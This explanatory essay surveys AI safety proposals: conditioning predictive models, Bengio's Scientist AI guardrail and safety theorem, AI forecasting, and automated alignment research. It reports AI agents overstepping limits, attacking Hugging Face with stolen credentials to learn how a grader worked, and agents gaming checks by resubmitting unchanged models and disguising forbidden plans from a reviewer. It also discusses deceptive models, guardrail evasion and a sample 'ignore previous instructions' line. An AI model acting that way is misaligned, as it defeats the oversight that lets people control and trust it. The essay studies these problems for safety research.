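Hubinger and colleagues would instead condition on nobody having acted on the prediction. People could commit in advance to ignore the prediction whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask the model about that case. This closely resembles Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle. It deals with the prediction's direct influence, but other AI systems might predict what the model would have output and act on that, so Hubinger and colleagues think the predicted world should contain no powerful AI at all. A predictor that never took the effects of its own answers into account would not need these precautions, and Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to train one.

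### Is prediction an easy objective to teach?

All these remedies assume the model really is a predictor. Developers see only the model's outputs during training, and an agent with hidden goals could also predict text well while waiting for an opportunity. Hubinger and colleagues believe prediction is easier to train into a model than any other objective they know of that might be both safe and useful.

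"Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that training a predictor is less likely to produce a deceptive model because the objective is simple. A good model of the world already contains most of what it takes to predict text, so the objective adds very little complexity. "Satisfy human preferences" adds a lot, because the model must also learn where in the world those preferences are and how to read them. Training may then more easily produce a system with some simple goal of its own that works out what people want and pretends to want the same. Text prediction also doesn't directly reward long-term planning or knowledge of the model's own situation, both of which a deceptive system would need.

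The approach is weakest where the model has to learn which data it is supposed to predict, because there may be no simple way to specify this. It might learn to predict "whatever appears on these websites", which is what people want. Or its predictions might account for every process that could have produced its data, including a computer simulation run by a future malign AI. That AI could then influence the model's predictions by changing what happens in the simulation. No prompt can rule this out, because any text that people put in the prompt could appear in the simulation too. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that developers will need to inspect the model's internal workings to be confident about which kind of prediction it learned. They argue that deception is less likely in a pure predictor, but their argument provides no test for whether a particular model is one.

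### After reinforcement learning

Hubinger and colleagues wrote when developers mostly used reinforcement learning to make models give answers that human raters liked. They considered it plausible, but uncertain, that the result was still a predictor with a condition built in, such as "the next text is helpful". A mathematical result by Tomek Korbak and colleagues gives some support to this. If developers penalise the model for moving away from the original predictor, then at the theoretical optimum:

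new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original predictor as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the original predictor gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the polite answer and 0 for the blunt one. The probability of the polite answer rises to about 23% if β is 1, and to more than 99.9% if β is 0.1. Training with a weak penalty therefore amounts to conditioning on overwhelming evidence, which makes strange authors likely.

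Training doesn't necessarily reach that optimum. It could also produce a model that pursues goals itself, using its ability to predict people with goals. Even if the result is still a predictor, nobody knows exactly which condition the reward has built into it. Training for helpfulness might lead the model to predict a helpful AI or one pretending to be helpful, since the two behave alike while raters are watching.

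This became a much bigger problem once companies began to train models to get correct answers and complete long tasks with software tools. The reward for writing a program that passes its tests depends little on whether a person would have written that program. Companies also teach their assistants to present themselves as AI systems, which is honest towards users but the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues recommended. Their remedies depend on the model predicting what a human author would write, and there is little reason to think that a prompt about human researchers achieves this with the leading models of 2026.

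A laboratory could still keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and use that as its predictor. The copy would probably be worse at long chains of reasoning, since developers now rely on reinforcement learning for this. Researchers would also have to avoid choosing prompts just because the answers look good. If they try a thousand prompts and keep the one whose answers impress them most, they are selecting for impressive text, much as reinforcement learning does, without knowing what that prompt led the model to infer. Conditioning has an advantage over ordinary training because people can understand the condition, but this advantage is hard to keep when a less careful method gives better results.

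### How well AI forecasts real events

The plan also needs a model that predicts well. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, they could cite only experiments with models like GPT-2, which forecast world events much less accurately than the combined judgement of human experts. Models improved quickly. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead, but projected that AI would overtake its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

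In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. On September 5th, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

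Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives some reasons for caution. Parity on ForecastBench means the results were statistically indistinguishable, and tournaments like the Metaculus Cup are not strict head-to-head tests. AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, show overconfidence, or miss connections that people would notice. Their great advantage is how much work they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the Ethiopian electoral board's website.

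Financial results sound more dramatic but are weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and the top traders' returns reflect luck as well as skill. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, made 6% on $100,000 between June and early September.

These forecasters are not the pure predictors that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes them as leading models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, in a scaffold that guides them through a long research process. When its author asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040, it started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. AI can now forecast many events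 about as well as the best people, but the systems that do this are agents. Their success is therefore little evidence of how a predictor without that extra training would perform.

Customers have begun to act on the forecasts, which makes self-fulfilling predictions a practical concern. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, clients of the British company Mantic use its forecasts in trading decisions, and Mantic has also worked for the British government. Many companies improve their systems by testing them on past events, using only information from before each event. A forecast can't change a past event, so this gives the system no reason to steer events. If a company instead rewarded its system for accuracy on forecasts that clients had already acted on, it would create the incentive in Demski's story.

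Conditional forecasting is the most relevant skill for asking about imaginary worlds. An example is "if this party wins, how likely is a stock market crash?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested this about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even a good conditional forecast doesn't show causation. A crash might be more likely after a party wins because the same bad news helps the party and hurts the market. This limitation matters a great deal to a government choosing a policy, but less to someone who only wants the text of a future paper.

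If a model predicts the paper a thousand scientists would have written after five years of work in a world without advanced AI, researchers can never score that prediction against a real outcome, as they can with an election forecast. They would have to judge the paper itself, which brings back the original problem of checking work that may be too difficult for them.

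## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Hubinger and colleagues look for prompts that make an already trained model's answers safe to read. Yoshua Bengio wants to change the training instead, to build what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains the world from observations and takes no actions in it. The proposal limits the system's agency but not its range of subjects or its ability, so Scientist AI would be general and possibly very capable.

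In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented the main safety argument and set out a mathematical framework for the predictor at the centre of the system.

### Three uses

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

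Scientists could use the system to speed up research, for example in medicine. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictions are enough to choose experiments, without an agent. Suppose a disease is equally likely to come from a virus or a faulty gene. If a drug trial would succeed 90% of the time in one case and 10% in the other, it would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the one bit needed to identify the cause. A trial with success rates of 55% and 45% would provide less than 0.01 bits. The system can calculate these values from its predictions, and people can decide whether to run the trial.

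Developers could also use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, with the predictor estimating the risk of each proposed action.

The remaining use is to help researchers build more advanced AI safely, which Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to do with agents. Researchers could ask whether a training method would produce a deceptive model. They would then not have to worry about who the predicted author is, as they would if they asked for the text of a future paper. But the answer might not help much, because an honest predictor may have to report a probability near 50% if nothing in the data resembles the proposed method.

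Bengio and colleagues also claimed in 2025 that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, whereas there is evidence that current systems become more prone to deception. They reasoned that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. This is a good reason to expect more accurate answers, but whether accuracy also makes the system safer depends on the rest of the design.

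### Recording who claimed what

A language model learns to imitate what people write, including text meant to flatter or persuade. To avoid this, LawZero would rewrite all the training data before training the predictor on it, a step called epistemic contextualisation. Most text becomes a record that a particular source made a statement at a particular time. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs, and proven statements appear as plain facts.

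| Source | Record in the training data |
| --- | --- |
| A company's announcement that its product is safe | The company stated on this date that its product is safe |
| A Flat Earth Society page | The society's page stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward |
| "Red is the best color" | This person said that red is the best colour |
| "Ignore previous instructions", hidden in a document | The document contains this sentence |
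| The output of a program | The program's result, as a fact |

The company example comes from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*. To illustrate what the rewriting changes, suppose half of all such products are safe, and companies announce that their product is safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. A model that predicts text should expect the announcement about 88% of the time. But someone who hears the announcement should raise their probability that the product is safe only from 50% to 54%. If the product then passes an independent test that 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones pass, that probability rises to 84%. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate whether the product is safe rather than predict what the company will write.

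The training data rarely contain the answer to that question. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that, for every claim in a record, training also includes the claim's truth as an unobserved variable. Nobody tells the predictor whether the product is safe, but a good estimate helps it explain test results, complaints and later announcements. In Christiano's diamond example, this is an attempt to ask about the diamond itself rather than the camera image.

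The attempt could fail if the predictor learns to treat "X is true" as "a well-informed person would say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the first meaning because one fact can explain many statements by different people, whereas a theory about what people say needs a separate explanation for each context. This is plausible for product safety, where tests and accidents reveal the facts. It is less convincing where nearly everyone shares the same mistake and no measurement contradicts it, because both interpretations then fit the data about equally well. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption and suggest tests, such as checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

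Bengio and colleagues also give requirements for the rewriting but no algorithm. This is a large gap, because people can't label trillions of words by hand. LawZero would probably need a language model for the job, and that model would have learned by the methods that LawZero distrusts. It is also often difficult to tell facts from claims. A table of measurements in a scientific paper could count as data or as the researchers' claim about their data. Recording fabricated measurements as facts would force the predictor to accept them, but recording every published measurement as a claim would leave very few facts to anchor the rest. Bengio and colleagues prefer to be cautious and treat a source as a claim unless there is a direct measurement or proof.

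### Direct answers and averaged answers

The predictor is supposed to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from combining a prior with the data. Here the prior covers an enormous range of theories about what causes what, and it favours theories with short descriptions. The data then raise the weight of theories that explain them well. Roughly:

P(answer | data) = sum over all theories of P(answer | theory, data) × P(theory | data)

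Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if it aims only at these probabilities. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because the data are misleading.

Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, so a neural network estimates the result. It can do this in a single step or with a second model, called the Explainer, which generates statements that might be relevant to the question. The predictor then estimates how likely these statements are, and the system averages over the possibilities.

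Lu and Bengio give the example of a software patch that might interrupt an essential service. Suppose the Explainer proposes the statement "the service depends on the function that the patch removes". The predictor gives this a probability of 30%. It puts the risk of an interruption at 80% if the statement is true and 2% if it is false. Together these imply an overall risk of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 25%. If the predictor's direct estimate of the risk was 5%, the two estimates are inconsistent, and training penalises such inconsistencies.

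An engineer can also use the explanation to decide what to check before installing the patch. Bengio and colleagues hope the explanation would also expose hidden scheming, since a false but reassuring one would have to fit the predictor's other probabilities. But they admit a network might contain information that never appears in its explanations. Their safety argument therefore has to cover predictors that give good explanations but still mislead people on the questions that matter most.

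### What consequence invariance rules out

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about a world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. The 2026 design also lets the predictor forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never rewards it for those effects. Because of this property, consequence invariance, Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested".

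Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and select it only for how well it explains that data. They must not reward an answer because it led to a good result. They also must not choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors after release, because that would favor a version that makes the world more predictable. They can add records of what happened after release to the data for a later training run.

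Software companies routinely keep whichever version did best with customers. LawZero would have to avoid doing this, which would be very tempting if one version of the guardrail blocked fewer of its customers' requests.

The formal definition uses swaps of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probabilities, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if, under every such swap, a predictor and its swapped counterpart get the same score and develop in the same way. A score that gave extra credit to predictors whose release made heads more likely would not meet this condition, because exchanging heads and tails would change which predictors got the credit.

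Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The probability of going up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor could push the number towards 5 without losing accuracy, by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

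Swapping up and down turns 3 into −3. A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at −3 has to forecast 25% at 3, so it can't push the number upwards from both places, as it would need to to reach 5. It could still push the number towards zero, because the swap doesn't move zero. If the numbers instead form a circle and the starting point is random, the predictor can't favour any position.

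The example also shows how much the formal property depends on symmetry, since it is hard to say what the mirror image of a stock market crash would be. Bengio and colleagues accept that protection depends on the number of suitable symmetries but don't analyse how many exist. They prove that the ideal posterior is consequence-invariant, but they don't expect this of every imperfect predictor during training. The property is also hard to check from outside. The plain rule against rewarding consequences is easier to enforce, because auditors can read the training code and the rules for choosing versions.

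### The guardrail rule

A scaffold decides whether to release an answer. For each one, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the system gives the answer and how likely it is if the system abstains. It then compares the two in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

excess = logit(P(harm if it answers)) − logit(P(harm if it abstains))

If the excess reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. Suppose harm has a probability of 0.001 if the system abstains and 0.004 if it answers. The log-odds are about −6.91 and −5.52, so the excess is about 1.39. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold withholds the answer.

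The rule measures relative risk. A threshold of 1 blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. It therefore blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to four in a million, but releases one that raises it from 10% to 20%, because the excess is only 0.81. Bengio and colleagues partly deal with the tiny probabilities by setting a minimum. If every probability below one in 100,000 counts as one in 100,000, the rule ignores the increase from one to four in a million. A developer who also wanted to block the increase from 10% to 20% would need a second limit, on the absolute increase in risk.

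Small risks can also add up. Ten answers might each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.5 and still pass the limit on single answers. If their effects accumulate, the log-odds rise by 5 and the probability goes from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use, and suggest that the scaffold could keep its answers within a fixed risk budget. They leave open how to show that the limit on single answers keeps the total within bounds.

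A forecast can influence the event it predicts, as with the bank whose customers react to a published risk of failure. If more than one forecast would come true if published, the scaffold also has to choose between them, using a written criterion such as the lowest probability of harm. People can inspect and dispute that criterion, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a network.

The rule also assumes that abstaining is safe. This is reasonable for most questions about chemistry, but not for a doctor who needs an answer during an emergency. The rule also requires people to define the harm. Lu and Bengio recount an Australian case in which a man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled the reservation of the person at the front, which it then couldn't restore. A guardrail that looked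 only for catastrophes would have allowed this.

### The safety theorem

Even with the right objective, training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates some harm, so that the guardrail releases answers it should have withheld. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm, compared with never answering, by more than the agreed total. Their theorem limits the chance of getting such a predictor at any point in training:

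P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, measured at the error level where that share is highest. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. The comparison is between predictors with similar errors because training favours accurate predictors, and the theorem concerns whether it also favours dangerous ones among those that are equally accurate.

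If R is one in a trillion and C is at most a million, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C could be a trillion, the limit is 100% and the theorem rules out nothing. The proof is a few lines long, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the arguments that R and C are small.

R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. To allow this, the chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^(−20,000).

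They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network doesn't learn each answer separately, so a single misconception, such as that people who joke about their symptoms are fine, could cause thousands of the errors. If 1% of predictors have this misconception, R is around 1%, not 10^(−20,000). The more detailed version of the argument counts the effective number of independent errors that a harm requires, which could be much smaller than the number of conversations.

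Low training error doesn't exclude such predictors either, because ten thousand wrong answers among a trillion possible questions barely change the average error. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, which helps, but they still rely on dangerous patterns being rare at every level of error.

C should be small because training never rewards harm or any other consequence, so an optimiser would need some accidental clue to find the dangerous predictors. This is the most valuable part of the argument, because it separates Scientist AI from systems rewarded for results. It rules out one strong push towards danger, but accidental clues could still be strong. For example, if the misconception about jokes is simpler to learn than the truth, training may well favour it.

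The theorem also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. If so, the predictor becomes as safe as the posterior in the limit, because it approaches the posterior as computing power grows. The theorem extends this result to predictors that are still imperfect, as every real one will be.

Researchers could try to refute the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. If they found many, R could not be small. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because an event too rare to appear in any test could still matter in a system that answers billions of questions.

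### Risks that remain with an honest predictor

The theorem covers only hidden misalignment in the predictor. It leaves out people who use accurate predictions to do harm, which is a serious omission for a system with broad scientific knowledge. A guardrail could refuse questions about weapons, but anyone who ran the predictor without the guardrail would get the answers.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest errors that don't form a pattern, or hazards that the data don't reveal. It defines a dangerous predictor using the posterior's estimate of harm, not the true probability. Suppose a new compound is toxic in a way that no earlier experiment suggests. The posterior may give harm a probability of 0.001, the predictor reports this accurately, and the guardrail allows the experiment. The predictor is not dangerous by the theorem's definition, even though the compound is toxic.

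These omissions matter more when the guardrail is checking a capable agent's plans. Suppose it blocks 99.99% of harmful plans. An agent that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass, and if harmful plans achieve its goal more easily, it may well choose one of them. This can happen even if the predictor never deceives anyone, because the agent only has to find plans that the predictor mistakenly judges safe. Bengio and colleagues also exclude adversarial questions from their analysis.

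### Whether the scaffold brings the agent back

As with Drexler's services, a loop of ordinary code could pursue a goal by repeatedly querying the predictor for the action most likely to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can be agentic even if its predictor isn't, and that their guarantees don't prevent such uses.

Lu and Bengio plan for the predictor to be used in agents. In their design, a scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates the benefits and harms before anything consequential happens. This improves on today's agents because the goal is written in code that people can read, and the component that judges the actions has no stake in their success. The means are less visible than the goal, because a search can find a plan that nobody anticipated. Scientist AI is therefore a way to build agents with a more trustworthy component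 judging their actions, rather than a way to keep AI non-agentic.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that such a guardrail might miss danger that builds up over many small actions. OpenAI's agents had found a shortcut to the answers in their test and wrongly believed that the automatic grader would check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. A competent guardrail should have blocked the use of stolen credentials, because the risks are obvious. But the trouble began in May, when agents started leaving notes for each other in a service meant for installing software. One note hardly changes the probability of a break-in. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a guardrail that judged each message separately could have allowed nearly all of them.

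The predictor can take earlier events into account if the scaffold supplies them, so the guardrail would need the whole group's history. Lu and Bengio also want controls around it, including limits on permissions, independent checks that the agent has identified its target correctly, and a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. These controls would be useful with any model, so they are worth building even if Scientist AI never works.

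LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions (LawZero, 2026). The 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, so LawZero's eventual products may depend on a safety case that doesn't exist yet. Someone with access to the weights could also remove the original limit by training the predictor further with rewards for results.

### Cost, and LawZero's progress so far

Greater safety requires more time or money, even if there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, as LawZero claimed in its July press release. If a guardrail checks for five kinds of harm, compares answering with abstaining for each, and averages over 20 explanations, it needs at least 200 estimates for a single action. An agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour would become much slower or more expensive, and its owner would be tempted to check only some of its actions.

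Training costs matter even more. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). He planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. The predictor in the 2026 paper can't start from an ordinary language model, which has already learned to imitate people, so LawZero would have to rewrite a huge amount of data and train from scratch.

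Bengio and colleagues argue that this need not make the predictor less capable, since the rewritten data keep all the original information and the predictor could in principle still predict the next word. They haven't tested whether it learns as much with the same computing power. Developers also couldn't reward it for real-world results, although they could still train it to find explanations that fit the data better.

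LawZero began with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Some reports put this funding at $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars. Early backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. This sum is large for AI safety, but less than a thousandth of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned to invest in data centres.

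LawZero has said its non-profit structure should insulate it from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But most of its money may now come from two governments, which presumably want to see products. Its plan for an evaluations team of roughly eight to ten people is therefore welcome. LawZero's 2026 job advertisement, *Director, Evaluations*, describes a team that is independent of the research and product groups and tests Scientist AI against leading language models.

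No one had publicly demonstrated Scientist AI at large scale by late 2026, and the 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero has published experiments on existing language models, including one in which models detected random noise added to their internal activity. Since developers use similar noise in training, a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. The result supports LawZero's worries about ordinary models but doesn't test Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

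Researchers could run a cheaper test before then. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an ordinary language model on rewritten data with the new objective. Researchers could then check whether it separates what is true from what people claim, and whether it estimates harm better than the original model. The result would carry no guarantee, because the model would first have been trained to imitate text. But if the fine-tuned model still repeated popular mistakes as facts, LawZero would have a strong reason to fix how the data is rewritten before paying to train a predictor from scratch.

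## AI help with alignment research and oversight

Scientist AI may take years to build. Until then, researchers who want AI to help with safety have to use existing models. Some steer a language model by hand and do most of the thinking themselves. Others have a model criticise a piece of work to help people judge it. The most ambitious want automated researchers, which also choose the methods and run the experiments.

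### Steering a model by hand

*Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus, proposes a way of working with base models, which are language models that have learned only to predict text. These models were bad at pursuing a goal, staying on topic in a long document, keeping track of present facts and behaving consistently. AI companies treated these weaknesses as faults to fix, but Kees Dupuis and janus saw the missing abilities as ones a dangerous agent would need, and wanted a person to supply them instead.

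They objected to automated research assistants for the same reason. An assistant good enough to transform alignment research would already have most of those pieces, so people would have little time to use it before someone built a dangerous agent. They thought this applied to oracles too, since a good oracle has to try to answer the question, break it into steps and avoid getting lost.

Their main example of a better tool is Loom, a program that displays a model's text as a tree. The user writes an opening, the model generates several continuations, and the user picks one to extend. She can delete a branch or go back to any earlier point and try again. She therefore supplies most of the direction, although the model writes most of the text. If she picks one of five continuations ten times in a row, she reads 50 passages but selects one of about ten million possible texts.

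Erratic output is less of a problem in alignment research than in a commercial chatbot. A company has to worry about its chatbot's worst answers, but a researcher can discard bad output. If one continuation in 20 contains a useful idea, 50 independent continuations will include at least one such idea about 92% of the time, though the researcher still has to recognise it.

Kees Dupuis and janus admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. Like Gwern, they see that making a tool more useful tends to make it more agentic. A missile is more accurate if a computer corrects its course in flight, but this moves some of the goal-directed behaviour into the machine. Loom has a similar weakness, since a record of which branches people choose is good data for training a model to choose by itself.

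Kees Dupuis and janus worry most that the tools would also speed up ordinary AI research. They suggest avoiding public demonstrations and restricting access, but expect this to get harder the better the tools work. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to the idea, mentions that participants in two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, worked on it in 2023. Companies have since built the agents that Kees Dupuis and janus hoped to postpone, so avoiding agents in safety research now does little to delay them. Working interactively still lets a person notice a mistake at the step where it happens, when it is easier to spot than in a finished paper.

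### Does a weak tool speed up the slow part?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that most such tools speed up the wrong part of the work. He wrote that he can code an experiment in hours to days but needs weeks to months to work out which experiment would be useful. If the coding takes two days and the thinking takes 40, a tool that writes the code instantly shortens the project by about 5%. A theorem prover can show him that his definitions don't let him prove what he wants, but not how close he is. A generator of random ideas is even less useful to him, because nearly all the ideas would ignore the known obstacles.

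Wentworth still found it plausible that tools comparable to a search engine could double a researcher's output, and he put the optimistic limit at five to ten times. He expected good tools to come only from people who had done the research themselves. For comparison, he guessed that a start-up making products for biology labs would be about ten times less likely to succeed if none of its founders had worked in a lab.

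One reader thought this too harsh on outsiders but doubted that anyone's tools would bring large gains. The reader suggested judging a tool by asking whether you would rather work nine hours a day without it or three hours with it. The reader estimated that even Google Scholar and mathematical software had multiplied research output by only 1.3 to 2.

Wentworth preferred tools that display what strong researchers keep track of in their heads, such as a concrete example to check each step of a proof against. His objection would be much weaker if AI could also work out which experiments are worth running, and recent experiments have tested whether it can.

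### AI critics

Another bottleneck is people's ability to judge work, which AI may be able to improve. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. Models wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some that the researchers had asked them to make misleading. Human evaluators who saw the critiques found more flaws than those who didn't. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques left out. This is a problem for oversight because people can't check a model's judgment without seeing the reasons for it.

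OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them as a reviewer would, and OpenAI used these examples to train a model called CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

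More recent evidence comes from entire research papers, which are harder to judge than a summary or a program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write papers and revise them in response to AI reviews. The reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made, for example that the agents had hand-picked their test cases. But the reviews listed fatal flaws next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When one lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, the agents took the recommendation too seriously.

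The agents' own reviewer didn't accept any drafts in fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers turned out to be bad, so a critic that rejects everything would have had the same record. The experiment also doesn't show whether people judge research better with AI reviews, which is the most important question for oversight. Someone who can't judge a paper alone may not be able to tell which of a critic's 20 objections is the serious one. A guardrail such as Scientist AI would make that decision for her.

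### The automated alignment researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a huge scale to help align stronger systems. It would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its checks caught them. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders had left. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued this research.

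Anthropic's work led to an experiment in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour:

| Failure | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that comes in a disguise |
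| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts something that it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
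| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently about things it doesn't know |

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the team's results so far, then proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the trained model.

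The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

fraction closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which makes it hard to do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%, and one that leaves any benchmark at its baseline gets zero.

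For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When another AI held conversations designed to provoke each failure, the methods did better on almost all of them. Having several benchmarks mattered, because improvements found with only one didn't carry over.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Running a team of five agents for that long cost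 roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and excluding the cost of chips, compared with $1,200 for a researcher who used the full eight hours.

As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison favours the agents. The humans couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A fairer test would let the humans use the same scoring program for a few days. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

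Human ideas didn't help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 where they chose their own direction. All of the agents could read the same literature survey, and they relied heavily on known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on work from 2023.

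The side effects may be larger than the headline result suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but their test could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models normally go through.

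Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, none of which became a winning method. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The true number could be higher, because another copy of Opus 4.8 did the final check on suspicious cases, and it may overlook the same things as the agents.

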